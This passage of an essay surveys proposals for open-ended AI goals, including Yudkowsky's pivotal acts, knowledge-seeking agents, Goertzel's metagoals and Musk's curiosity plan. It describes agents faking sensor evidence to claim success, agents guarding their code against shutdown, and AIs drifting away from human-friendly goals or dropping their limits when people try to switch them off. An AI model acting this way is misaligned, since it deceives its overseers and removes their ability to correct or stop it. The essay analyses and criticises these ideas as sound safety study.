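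Yudkowsky now relies on real people to correct the AI. His car-painting machine has an abort button, which must also stop anything the machine has set in motion. If it is halfway through making nanomachines, they must switch off too. The machine must ask before it develops new technology or takes over new resources. In 2000, Yudkowsky expected a friendly AI to free itself from this kind of interference.

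Even a small job is easy to specify badly. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, the AI researcher Paul Christiano passed on a story from Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning. A robot that was supposed to put a block into a slot held the block far from the slot, in a position where the cameras showed it inside. Adding information about the position of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem. A much more capable machine could find mismatches between the specified task and the intended one that its designers wouldn't notice so easily.

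The main drawback of the plan is that somebody has to choose the tasks. Whoever gives the orders can use the AI for selfish ends, and the temptation lasts for as long as they use it. Extrapolated volition was partly meant to avoid this. Arbital's *AI alignment* describes an AI that needs no further direction as the hardest kind to build safely but the one with the least moral hazard.

The task also has to be large. Painting cars would do nothing to stop another group from building a dangerous AI the following year, which is the problem Legg had raised. The plan therefore needs a "pivotal act", which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as a good event that decisively settles a win or makes one much more likely. One example that has been discussed is scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running them as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them about 27 years to work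 on AI safety for every day that passed outside. This task has an end, but a machine that could do it would be extremely powerful.

Some people want a team with a safe AGI to use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022), found the arguments for this flawed and thought the idea harmed the institutions that adopted it. *Pivotal acts means something specific* defends pivotal acts against general objections such as "heroism never makes a big difference in real life", arguing that no one can tell from a general rule whether the present situation is an exception. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address Critch's point about institutions. A company that plans to shut down its rivals gives them a reason to fear it long before it has an AI that could shut them down.

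### Christiano's objection

Christiano thought the genie gave up a great deal for very little extra safety. Commenting on Arbital, he argued that a genie needs a person to make every medium-term or long-term decision. People would soon need advice from other AIs to make those decisions, and those AIs would need more human decisions, so the human effort could grow exponentially. He preferred an AI that predicts what instructions a person would give and follows them.

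Christiano's argument starts with any genie that is safe when people are involved. Suppose someone modifies it so that, each time it would consult a person, it does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the person's answer and acts as if the person had given it. Christiano claimed that the modified genie would fail catastrophically only if the original would have failed too or if the modified genie made a wrong prediction. He also expected most wrong predictions to be harmless. The modified genie doesn't need a complete theory of human values to predict that users won't give orders that get them killed.

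Yudkowsky mostly accepted the first claim, but he expected the predictions to fail at the most critical moments. He imagined ten barrels that a person can see into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls and the person says "red" each time, so the AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white ones. The AI's guess is reasonable given what it has observed, but to the person it is an obvious blunder.

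He also worried about small errors adding up. Suppose a person would raise a vital objection in about one round of orders in a hundred. An AI that always acts on the most likely answer would predict no objection in any round, however many rounds there were. It could avoid this by sampling its predicted answers according to their probabilities, but that wouldn't help with the barrels.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to think that people who already had a safe genie and a very good predictor could gradually step back from the genie. The argument doesn't explain how to build the safe genie, and Christiano said it covered only one step of his approach. Yudkowsky thought a cautious genie could be easier to build because it might make a burrito safely without predicting what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making.

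### From choosing a goal to calling for a halt

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky said he would settle for an AGI that carried out one pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he didn't think existing techniques were on course to achieve even that. He expected a sovereign AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes to be far too complicated to get right on the first try, and to refuse correction afterwards. He thought a corrigible AI was somewhat more feasible but still likely to end in disaster, because letting people switch it off or change its goals conflicts with instrumental goals he expected any general intelligence to have.

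He also doubted that a smaller task would help. He argued that an AI weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop other people from building a dangerous one. His evidence was that nobody had named a task that avoided this problem, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that no such task exists.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, is about the more basic problem of giving an AI any intended goal. Developers train a modern AI until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into it, so it may end up with goals that nobody intended. If developers can't reliably give an AI a particular goal, it hardly matters whether they would prefer a bounded or an open-ended one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an international agreement to stop work towards superintelligence.

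Two of the premises behind this conclusion date from 1998. One is that a superintelligence might kill people for their atoms, and the other is that a short list of rules wouldn't make an AI good. They became reasons not to build a superintelligence once Yudkowsky stopped believing that it would discover the right goal for itself. He also continued to fear that someone else would cause a disaster first, though the threat changed from grey goo to other people's AI. The seed AI and the pivotal act were both attempts to prevent such a disaster by building something powerful first, whereas a halt would require the other builders to stop as well.

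## Agents built to maximise knowledge

While Yudkowsky was moving towards limited tasks, a few other researchers were mathematically defining an open-ended goal for agents, which was to learn as much as possible about the world. As in the 1998 plan, nobody has to tell the agent what is valuable, but this goal is much more definite because a program can calculate how much the agent has learned. It can measure how much a better theory shortens the agent's record of its experience, or how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty.

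### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. His paper *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) treats a good explanation as a short description. Newton's law of gravity fits into a few lines of computer code and predicts most of a falling apple's path, so a computer using it can store the paths of many apples in far fewer bits. Einstein's general relativity saves still more bits by explaining small deviations from Newton's predictions.

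Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it does and observes. It spends some of its computing time looking for better ways to compress this record, and whenever it finds one, it gets a reward:

reward = length of the record under the old model − length of the same record under the new model

The agent then chooses the actions it expects to earn the most future reward. This leads it to things it can't yet compress but expects to learn to compress.

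Suppose the agent watches a lamp for 1,000 seconds and notes each second whether it is on or off, which takes 1,000 bits. It then notices that the lamp alternates. Storing that rule and the number of seconds might take 40 bits, so the agent earns a reward of 960, the number of bits saved. It earns almost nothing for watching the same lamp for another 1,000 seconds, because it can already predict what the lamp will do. It earns nothing for watching a lamp that flickers at random, because no rule will shorten the record. In this theory, something is interesting only while the agent is getting better at compressing it.

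Schmidhuber offered curiosity mainly as an aid to other goals. When outside rewards are rare, it gives an agent something to do in the meantime, and what the agent learns may help it later. He assumed that a better explanation of the past can only help, "ignoring the possibility that curiosity may actually be harmful". But if the agent has no outside reward, compression progress becomes its only goal.

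### Information gain and the coin

Schmidhuber's agent has limited computing power, so it can discover something new in old data. The AI researcher Laurent Orseau studied idealised agents that immediately work out everything their evidence implies, so they can learn only from new observations. He started from AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the world completely, so the agent needs no teacher.

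*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with working demonstrations of agents that maximise knowledge, explains their appeal. An ordinary learning agent has to divide its time between exploring and collecting the rewards it already knows about, and AIXI may stop exploring too early. An agent that values only knowledge doesn't face this choice. Knowledge also looks less arbitrary than a reward a programmer made up.

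Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined an agent whose goal is to gather as much information about the unknown world as possible. The agent has a list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each a probability p. Its uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the hypotheses. The information gain from an observation is then:

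information gain = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 90% of the time, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Its uncertainty is 1 bit. The chance of heads on the first toss is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7.

| First toss | Chance | Probability that the coin is weighted | Uncertainty left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
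| Heads | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.940 bits | 0.060 bits |
| Tails | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.650 bits | 0.350 bits |

The expected gain is 0.7 × 0.060 + 0.3 × 0.350 = 0.147 bits. The agent learns more from tails because a weighted coin rarely lands that way. A toss can make the agent less certain. If the first toss is tails and the second is heads, the second toss raises the agent's uncertainty from 0.65 to 0.83 bits. But the expected gain from another toss is never negative.

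Ten tosses yield about 0.76 bits of information on average, and after 100 tosses the agent has less than 0.00002 bits left to learn on average. The tosses can never yield more than 1 bit in total, because the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

The agent's effort is therefore unbounded even though its goal has a maximum. However often the agent has tossed the coin, another toss has a slightly positive expected gain, so an agent with no other goal keeps tossing. Arbital's broomstick keeps pouring water for the same reason. The agent would also have reason to build a machine that tosses faster, or to cut the coin open to see how its weight is distributed. Cutting it open might settle the question at once but would destroy the coin.

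The example also shows that the goal "understand everything" leaves much for a programmer to decide. The agent earns nothing for studying the portrait on the coin, because both of its hypotheses concern only the coin's weight. *AIXIjs* describes knowledge as an objective quantity only once the hypotheses and their starting probabilities have been chosen. In 1998, Yudkowsky hoped to avoid giving an AI arbitrary goals. A knowledge-seeking agent only partly achieves this, because someone still has to decide which differences between possible worlds are worth learning.

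### The noisy television

Surprise is easier to measure than information gain, but it is a poor substitute. Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious program, in 1990, for errors in its predictions, but by 1991 he had switched to rewarding improvements in the predictor. Orseau's 2011 agents sought observations that they considered improbable. Seeking improbable observations works in a world without randomness, where anything unexpected rules out at least one hypothesis, but in a random world the agent learns nothing from much of what surprises it.

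The first toss of the coin carries 0.881 bits of surprise on average. Only 0.147 of those bits are information about which coin the agent has. The other 0.734 come from the randomness of the toss and would remain even if the agent already knew which coin it had. Once the agent is sure that the coin is fair, each toss carries a full bit of surprise and no information about the coin.

An agent that maximises surprise would prefer television static to almost anything else it could watch. If each frame of static is one of 1,024 equally likely patterns, every frame brings 10 bits of surprise, no matter how many the agent has already seen. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent might watch such a screen forever.

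The *AIXIjs* demonstration puts the agents in a small grid world where one square produces random observations. The agents that seek surprise get stuck watching that square, while the one that seeks information gain ignores it and explores the rest of the grid. All of that agent's hypotheses predict the same randomness from the square, so watching it can't help the agent choose between them.

A real agent can't be so sure that something is random. An encrypted film looks like static to anyone without the key, so the agent has to decide how long to search for a pattern. Schmidhuber's agent loses interest in data that seem likely to stay incompressible, judging by experience so far, or that would take too much effort to compress compared with other data. This rule is sensible, but the agent will sometimes waste time on noise or abandon something it could have understood.

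### Infinitely many hypotheses

The 2013 agent can work with infinitely many hypotheses, provided someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Orseau and colleagues were especially interested in the case where the list contains every environment a computer could simulate, including those with random events.

An infinite list may still have a ceiling. If the hypotheses have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total uncertainty is

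1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2 bits

and the agent can't expect to learn more than that, however long it lives. If the probabilities shrink more slowly, the sum can be infinite. This happens with the standard form of Solomonoff's prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. Too many long programs share the remaining probability for the sum to settle.

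Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's expected information gain over an infinite future may not converge. If two plans both promise infinite knowledge, the agent can't tell which is better. Leike gives two remedies: start with probabilities whose total uncertainty is finite, or discount the future. With a discount of 1% a day, a bit learned 100 days from now counts for 0.37 of a bit learned today.

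Discounting lets the agent compare plans but doesn't set a date to stop, and neither do some finite horizons. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, let the end of the period that counts depend on the current time. In Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the knowledge-seeking agent cares only about how much it will know a fixed number of steps from now. That date moves one step later every time the agent acts, so it never arrives. Similarly, a cave robot that must always prepare for next Friday never reaches its deadline, unlike one that must finish by noon on a particular Friday.

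Some hypotheses may also survive any amount of evidence. An agent can't rule out that emeralds are green now but will turn blue next Tuesday, and if they are still green on Wednesday, it can't rule out that they will turn blue the following week. An agent that wants to eliminate all uncertainty may therefore never finish, even if its initial uncertainty was finite.

A designer could stop the search by setting a minimum for expected information gain. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, explores only while the expected gain is above a threshold, and otherwise pursues ordinary rewards. With a fixed threshold of 0.01 bits per toss, an agent with the coin would make at most 100 tosses on average, because it has only 1 bit to gain and each toss must have an expected gain of at least 0.01 bits. The threshold limits the number of experiments but not the resources each one may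 use.

Lattimore's design, however, lowers the threshold towards zero over time so that the agent never permanently stops exploring. With a fixed threshold, the agent might stop looking for better ways of earning rewards and settle permanently for a poor one. A designer who wants the search to end has to accept that risk.

### Agents that deceive their own sensors

Mark Ring and Orseau examined another danger, that a capable agent might achieve its goal by tampering with what it observes. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to show it anything, or leave the box alone and see the world as it is. They compared four agents with unlimited computing power.

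| What the agent wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| The highest reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum permanently |
| Observations that show it has achieved a particular goal | Produces those observations |
| Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | Avoids using the box consistently |

The reward-seeking agent weighs the maximum reward it would certainly get from a working box against the chance that no box exists. If it earns an average reward of r out of a possible 1 by working without the box, it will use the box once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly sooner. For r = 0.5, the threshold is about 67%.

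The goal-seeking agent is much quicker to use the box. Its goal is bounded, since it can succeed only once and score at most 1, but it judges success entirely by its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the real job takes 20 steps and the box can fake the evidence in three. By Ring and Orseau's inequality, the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 131,072. Chelsea Finn's block-holding robot made a similar mistake on a small scale. Giving the goal a maximum score and a clear end point doesn't help if the agent can fake the evidence that it has finished.

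The knowledge-seeking agent can't use the delusion box as a shortcut, because it wrote the program the box runs and so learns nothing new from the output. The most it can learn is that its world contains a delusion box. To find out which of the possible worlds with a delusion box it lives in, it has to observe the world outside the box. Orseau told MIRI that rewards can easily be faked but knowledge can't, and that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

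Ring and Orseau present these results mostly as arguments rather than proofs, and the argument about knowledge depends on the agent having unlimited computing power. An agent with limited power doesn't know in advance everything its programs will produce. It could calculate enormous tables of prime numbers or generate intricate pictures, and gradually find patterns in them. Schmidhuber's definition of curiosity explicitly includes creating new regular data as well as discovering it, which is how he accounts for artists. An agent built to maximise compression progress might therefore stop studying the outside world and work only on puzzles it creates. It would really be learning, so this wouldn't be self-deception, but someone who asked for an understanding of the universe wouldn't get what they had in mind.

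Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so an agent can in effect die. Under simple conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive, because it can have the maximum reward as long as nobody interferes with it. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it can't learn if something else replaces it, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it. Ring and Orseau found that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

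They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best kind on which to base an artificial general intelligence. That conclusion is reasonable by their standard, which was whether an agent does what its designers specified, but it doesn't follow that the agent would be safe for anyone else. People who wanted to switch it off or change its goal would be among the threats to its code. And because it can't satisfy itself with fake observations, it has to act on the real world.

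### Would a curious AI protect life?

Schmidhuber thinks curiosity would give very advanced AIs a reason to treat life well, a view summed up in the headline of The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). But in an interview that year with the consulting firm BCG, he said that superintelligent AIs would be interested mostly in one another and less in humans, just as frogs are interested mostly in other frogs. He combined the two ideas in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* (2018), saying that AIs would be fascinated by life at first but lose interest once they understood it. In a more recent interview, he argued that AI scientists would be fascinated by their own origins and so would want to protect life rather than harm it, though other AIs and expansion into space would interest them more. Elon Musk has made a similar argument for an AI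 that wants to understand the universe, and the writer Scott Alexander has disputed Musk's argument.

A paperclip maximiser has no use for a rainforest except as material, but a knowledge-seeking agent that destroyed one before studying it would lose a great deal of information. Orseau and colleagues showed that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would have nothing left to learn. People are also much harder to learn about than a coin. They keep producing new languages, music and theories, so an AI might go on learning from them for a very long time.

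But the reward comes from learning, so it falls to zero once the agent has nothing left to learn. Schmidhuber's lamp-watcher has no reason to keep the lamp once it knows the pattern. Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will lose interest in life, which follows directly from his formula. An AI would therefore lose its motive to protect life just when it understood life well enough to do without it. It would still have a reason to keep its records, since Schmidhuber tells the agent to store all its data and calls the data "holy". By this measure, an AI that had recorded every species in enough detail would lose little when the species died out.

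Even before the AI had finished studying life, life would have to compete with other uses of the same material. If a city yields 100 bits of new knowledge a day and a telescope made from its steel would yield 1,000, an agent that only maximises new knowledge would choose the telescope. People would have to be more interesting than anything the AI could build in their place, and Schmidhuber expects other AIs to be more interesting than people. He told BCG that humans don't set out to kill ants just because humans are smarter, and that there are still a great many ants. This is true, but people building a road rarely move the anthills first, and the survival of ants in general doesn't protect the ones in the road's path.

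Curiosity can also be a motive for harm. An agent learns most from situations whose outcome it can't predict, and ordinary life becomes fairly predictable after a while. Nobody knows exactly what would happen to a large city that lost all its electricity for a year, so an AI that wanted only knowledge would have a reason to cause such a blackout. It might also do harm to learn something sooner. Suppose it can learn 8 bits about an animal today by dissecting it, or 10 bits by watching it live and getting the results in 100 days. With a discount of 1% a day, the 10 bits are worth only about 3.7 today, so the agent dissects the animal. Without a discount, it would watch the animal, as long as watching did teach it more.

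The agent tends to avoid traps, meaning situations in which it can't learn anything more, but this doesn't rule out such experiments. Human extinction would be irreversible, but it wouldn't trap an AI that could go on to study stars, mathematics or other AIs.

Finally, a better telescope, a larger particle accelerator and more memory would all help the agent to learn, so Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals fully applies to an AI that wants to know everything. Schmidhuber expects AIs to spread through the solar system, the galaxy and then the rest of the visible universe, according to a statement on organism.earth. AIs might have little reason to fight humans over one planet if most of what they want is in space, but in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent can strip a region of resources without caring about the region. An AI built on Earth would also have to make its first probes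 and telescopes from materials found there.

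## Goertzel's case for goals that change as the AI grows

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants an AI's goals to be open-ended, so that an AI that grows far beyond its first version can adopt different goals. A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, may never finish learning, but learning remains its only goal. Goertzel founded a series of conferences on artificial general intelligence and runs SingularityNET, a project to develop AI on a decentralised network. He has argued for some version of this idea since at least 2010. Yudkowsky's 1998 design also let the AI change its goals, but only until it found the right one, whereas Goertzel expects no such end point.

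### Outgrowing a goal

In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel distinguishes the goals a mind thinks it has from the goals its behaviour serves. At his first start-up, in the late 1990s, he believed he was giving equal weight to making money and building advanced AI. Looking back at what he did, he put the split at about 30% money and 70% AI. Goals can also change without anyone deciding they should. Goertzel knew people who took dull, well-paid jobs to save up for another goal, gradually lost interest in that goal, and kept the jobs for their own sake.

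Goertzel expected an AI's top-level goals to change as it grew, and he welcomed this. A mind that becomes more intelligent may come across goals that its earlier versions couldn't have understood. Goertzel argued that it can't adopt them by following some other goal, because a goal that determined how the rest were revised would be the real top-level goal. He concluded that the change has to come from spontaneous activity that serves no goal. He proposed growth, choice and joy as top-level goals, but left each mind to work out what they mean.

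Goertzel later found support in the work of David "Weaver" Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, both of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. Their term "open-ended intelligence" describes a process in which many different parts interact, coordinate more and more closely, and form new individuals. No goal given in advance directs the process. Their examples include evolution, brain development, and beehives.

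In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) used this idea to argue against treating a growing mind as a maximiser of a fixed reward. A growing child becomes interested in fundamentally different things, as well as getting better at obtaining what a toddler wants. An AI that keeps maximising its original goals will never develop in this sense. Goertzel accepted that someone could probably invent a utility function to fit whatever a person does, but he compared this to ancient astronomers adding extra circles to their model of the planets to make it match the sky.

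This is a reasonable description of people, but it doesn't show that an AI must develop as they do. Goertzel notes that a child's DNA helps trigger each stage of development. An AI would have nothing similar unless somebody built it in or it arose by accident.

Goertzel's undated essay *Open-Ended Motivations* raises a different objection to maximising expected reward. Suppose a drug does 10 units of good to half of all patients and 10 units of harm to the rest. The average effect is 0, the same as no treatment. Goertzel would have the AI keep both groups in mind, since thinking about them might change how it defines the treatment, or even what it counts as a reward. An AI that maximises expected reward could redefine the treatment, because it can calculate that a test to tell the patients apart would be worthwhile, but it has no reason to change what it counts as a reward.

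The essay proposes two drives instead of a fixed reward. Individuation means remaining a distinct individual, and self-transcendence means growing into something that one's present self couldn't understand. The two conflict, but Goertzel thinks an open-ended mind has to pursue both. He adds the goal of enabling all other systems to do the same. This is the goal that might protect people, but the essay doesn't explain what the AI should do when its own growth and theirs need the same resources.

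### Mickey Mouse and the paperclips

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, challenged Goertzel in a written debate, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). They discussed an AI whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by Goertzel's own goals, and that the AI would be unlikely to change it.

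Goertzel answered that working everything out from explicit goals takes a great deal of computing, so any real mind relies partly on other processes, which may draw it away from some goals and towards others. He defined a stupid goal roughly as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could revise its goals through experience. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid in this sense.

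In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel proposed replacing Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with an "Interdependency Thesis," which holds that intelligence and final goals are closely linked in practice. He thought a superintelligence built only to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up with a less idiotic goal. A reader pointed out that some people happily spend their lives on pi.

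If Goertzel is right that the goals of real minds drift, they won't necessarily improve. A process strong enough to make one AI abandon a bad goal could also make another abandon a good one.

Goertzel's criticisms of Bostrom in his 2015 review are stronger where they concern probability. He points out that thermodynamics allows a person's head to turn spontaneously into a robotic three-headed chicken, yet nobody worries about it. Similarly, knowing that a superintelligence could in principle have any goal tells us little about which goals are likely. Bostrom's claim that certain instrumental goals are useful for a "wide range" of final goals has the same weakness, since nobody knows whether the range covers 90% of likely minds or 0.01%.

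Goertzel also doubted that AIs would preserve their goals if they competed for power. An AI that only builds successors with its own goals has fewer designs to choose from than a rival that will build anything, so the rival should win. The winners, in his account, care only about creating the most powerful successors, but he didn't think such a contest was likely.

Goertzel agreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AI free to modify itself would probably abandon the human-friendly goals it started with, and he partly agreed that its new goals would have little in common with human values. But he rejected the conclusion that this would probably kill everyone. He therefore saw no point in trying to guarantee that an AI would keep its first goals forever, and preferred to ask how people could take part in whatever came next.

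In the essay on motivations, Goertzel answers the paperclip maximiser differently. He argues that no open-ended intelligence would cover the universe with paperclips, because it would destroy itself in the process. If a paperclip maximiser did exist, he would class it as a "rogue physical process" like an atom bomb. Classing it this way doesn't make it safe, since an atom bomb can kill people without being intelligent.

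### From free drift to metagoals

Goertzel had some interest in keeping goals stable. In the first part of the 2012 debate he mentioned GOLEM, his design for a superintelligence that might keep its initial goals while it modified itself, though he didn't know whether anyone could build it. In 2020 he considered an AI whose goal includes improving that goal in keeping with its original spirit. He compared the resulting series of goals to the Koch snowflake, a shape that gains ever smaller bumps along its edge. The first few versions of the shape look quite different from each other, but the hundredth is almost the same as the one before. He tentatively concluded that a very advanced AI might keep its goals nearly constant, but that there was no known reason to expect this of an early AI with roughly human goals. If so, the goals would settle only after most of the drift had happened.

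In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) argues that an AI should either keep its top-level goals roughly the same (goal stability) or change them at a limited pace (moderated goal evolution). In 2010 he had set no limit on the pace. He still considers it foolish to expect firm control over advanced AI, and aims only to improve the odds.

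Goertzel doesn't think making an AI's goals unchangeable would work, because the parts of the AI that can change would find ways around the part that can't, or the AI would persuade or bribe someone to alter it. He would instead give the AI a metagoal, a goal about how to manage its other goals. The AI would spend most of its time on its ordinary goals and some effort on making sure that its self-modifications respect the metagoal. Goertzel himself argued in 2010 that a goal in charge of revising the others is the real top-level goal. By that argument, the simplest version of his 2024 design still has a fixed top-level goal, because the AI can't change its metagoal.

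### A shrinking drift

For goal stability, the metagoal is to make each change in the AI's goals smaller than the last:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

Here G(t) stands for the AI's goals at time t, N is the length of one period, and d measures how far apart two sets of goals are. The constant c is less than 1.

Suppose an AI gives 90% of its weight to human welfare and 10% to its own research. In the first period it moves 8 percentage points from welfare to research, and in each later period it moves less than in the one before. The table shows the weight left on welfare.

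| Periods | Each change is half the last | Each change is nine-tenths of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 78% | 75% |
| 5 | 74.5% | 57% |
| 10 | 74% | 38% |
| Eventually | 74% | 10% |

The total change is the first change divided by 1 minus the ratio, so it is 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 points in the first case and 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80 points in the second. In both cases the changes shrink, as the metagoal requires, and the goals stabilize, but in the second case human welfare has lost nearly all its weight.

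Goertzel expects real goals to settle less neatly, because unpredictable events will keep disturbing them. The changes would shrink to a small, steady level but not stop. He compares the metagoal to a force that pulls a swinging object back to rest. But the condition compares each change only with the previous change, not with the original goals, so small changes can add up. A weight that starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at random each period will typically be about 20 points from where it started after 400 periods.

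Goertzel's argument that the goals will settle relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If a process brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed ratio, repeating it leads from every starting point to the same end point. He claims that the metagoal would, on average, bring two AIs with different goals closer together in this way, but that doesn't follow. An AI that starts at 90% and one that starts at 50% could both drop by 8 points, then 4, then 2 and so on. Both would satisfy the metagoal, yet they would always be 40 points apart. If the theorem did apply, anyone hoping to choose an AI's goals would be worse off, because every AI would end up with the same pattern of goals however it began.

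Goertzel sketches his proofs without completing them, and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, a rare shock could change the goals greatly all at once, or d could leave out something important, so that the goals look stable while changing in ways d doesn't measure. The AI might also gradually work around the metagoal as it modifies itself, which is the problem the metagoal was supposed to solve.

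More flexible versions also let the AI revise the metagoal and the measure d, as long as those changes shrink too. Goertzel argues that a more intelligent AI will probably find better ways to compare goals. But the AI judges each new measure by the old one, so a mistake in the first measure could affect all the later ones.

### What moderated evolution permits

Moderated goal evolution aims for a steady pace of change. The AI estimates the most its goals could plausibly change over a given interval, compares this with a target, and closes part of the gap each time. If the estimate starts at 10 percentage points a month, the target is 2 and the gap halves at each step, successive estimates are 10, 6, 4 and 3, approaching 2. The goals can keep changing indefinitely. At 2 points a month in the same direction, a 90% weight on human welfare would reach zero in 45 months.

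Goertzel thinks this may sometimes be easier than keeping goals stable, for instance when the world has changed so much that the old goals no longer fit it. He also describes a version for AIs with enormous computing power. The AI would set a maximum size for each change and search through possible self-modifications, perhaps by simulating them. It would have a reason to remain simple enough to understand itself. It would also have to stay within a bounded range of possible systems. Goertzel suggests that limits on processors and energy could set that range, though they wouldn't rule out goals that are bad for people.

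In practice, Goertzel expects AIs to combine these approaches in a hybrid metagoal. The AI would normally favour moderated evolution, but would use goal stability or simpler methods when it lacked the computing power or circumstances didn't suit moderated evolution. If it was falling far short of its ordinary goals, it would lean towards changing them, even if it couldn't be sure of keeping the changes moderate. If its survival or growth seemed impossible under either approach, it could drop both and turn to "more adventurous self-modification".

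That last permission is dangerous. An AI might conclude that it could not survive because people were about to switch it off, or that it could not grow because they refused to upgrade it. The limits on its goals would then lapse just as people were trying to restrain it.

### Whether the goals would still include people

Muehlhauser's main worry was that human values are complex and fragile, and that people are still confused about what they want. If an AI's goals can change in many directions, few of those directions are likely to suit humans. In the second part of the debate, he said he still didn't see why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it, when keeping the goal would help the system achieve it.

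Goertzel replied that he doubted anyone could usefully describe a superhuman mind as optimising anything. In the first part, he had recalled a similar worry from Anna Salamon, one of Muehlhauser's co-authors, who argued that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. He had answered that this is irrelevant because nobody plans to build a random mind. People would start with friendly-looking goals, raise the AI with care and make it part of society. In the 2015 review, he expected human values to turn into post-human ones roughly as caveman values turned into modern ones. But at the end of the 2012 debate, he admitted that his intuition was far stronger than his arguments, and said the same of his opponents. He could fully defend only the claim that OpenCog, his open-source AI project, might plausibly produce a benevolent AI if people raised it properly.

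A good upbringing is a fair reason to expect an AI to start well, but a much weaker reason to expect it to turn out well after thousands of revisions, especially as Goertzel expects a self-modifying AI to leave its first goals behind. The comparison with cavemen doesn't help much either, because modern people still have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, whereas an AI that redesigns itself might keep nothing from its first version.

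The metagoal results mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the AI continues to follow its metagoal and that someone has found a good way to measure distance between goals. Even then, they limit only how quickly goals change, so people's place in those goals could still shrink to almost nothing. A designer could instead require every later goal to stay within a fixed distance of the original ones. That would address Muehlhauser's worry more directly, if the measure of distance were suitable and the AI kept to the rule. But it would also stop the AI from outgrowing its first goals, which Goertzel wants it to be free to do.

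## Musk's plan for an AI that wants to understand the universe

Goertzel expects an advanced AI to outgrow its first goals, but Elon Musk hopes that one open-ended goal will keep an AI on humanity's side however intelligent it becomes. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-founded the AI company OpenAI in 2015 and left its board a few years later. In July 2023 he launched a competitor, xAI, which later made the chatbot Grok. McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* that he planned to build a good artificial general intelligence with "the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe".

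### Curiosity in place of morality

Musk presented this purpose as a safety measure. He argued that an AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible would favour humanity, because a universe with people is much more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Schmidhuber makes a similar claim about curious AIs.

Musk gave two reasons for not programming morality into an AI instead. One was that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. The other was the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's wicked double in the Super Mario games. The idea is that teaching an AI to behave well also teaches it what the exact opposite is, and a small disturbance might flip it from one to the other.

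Scott Alexander, who writes a blog on science and society, replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), three days after the launch discussion. He sympathised with Musk's first reason, because he also disliked the idea of permanently building one group's values into AI. He saw little evidence for the second, the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Nazis, and when he tried to trick it into saying good things about Hitler, it refused. One model's refusals don't prove much, but Alexander also pointed out that curiosity would be just as easy to flip. If the effect is real, Musk might end up with an AI that prefers dull moon rocks to people. The effect is therefore no reason to choose curiosity over morality.

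### Why curiosity might not protect people

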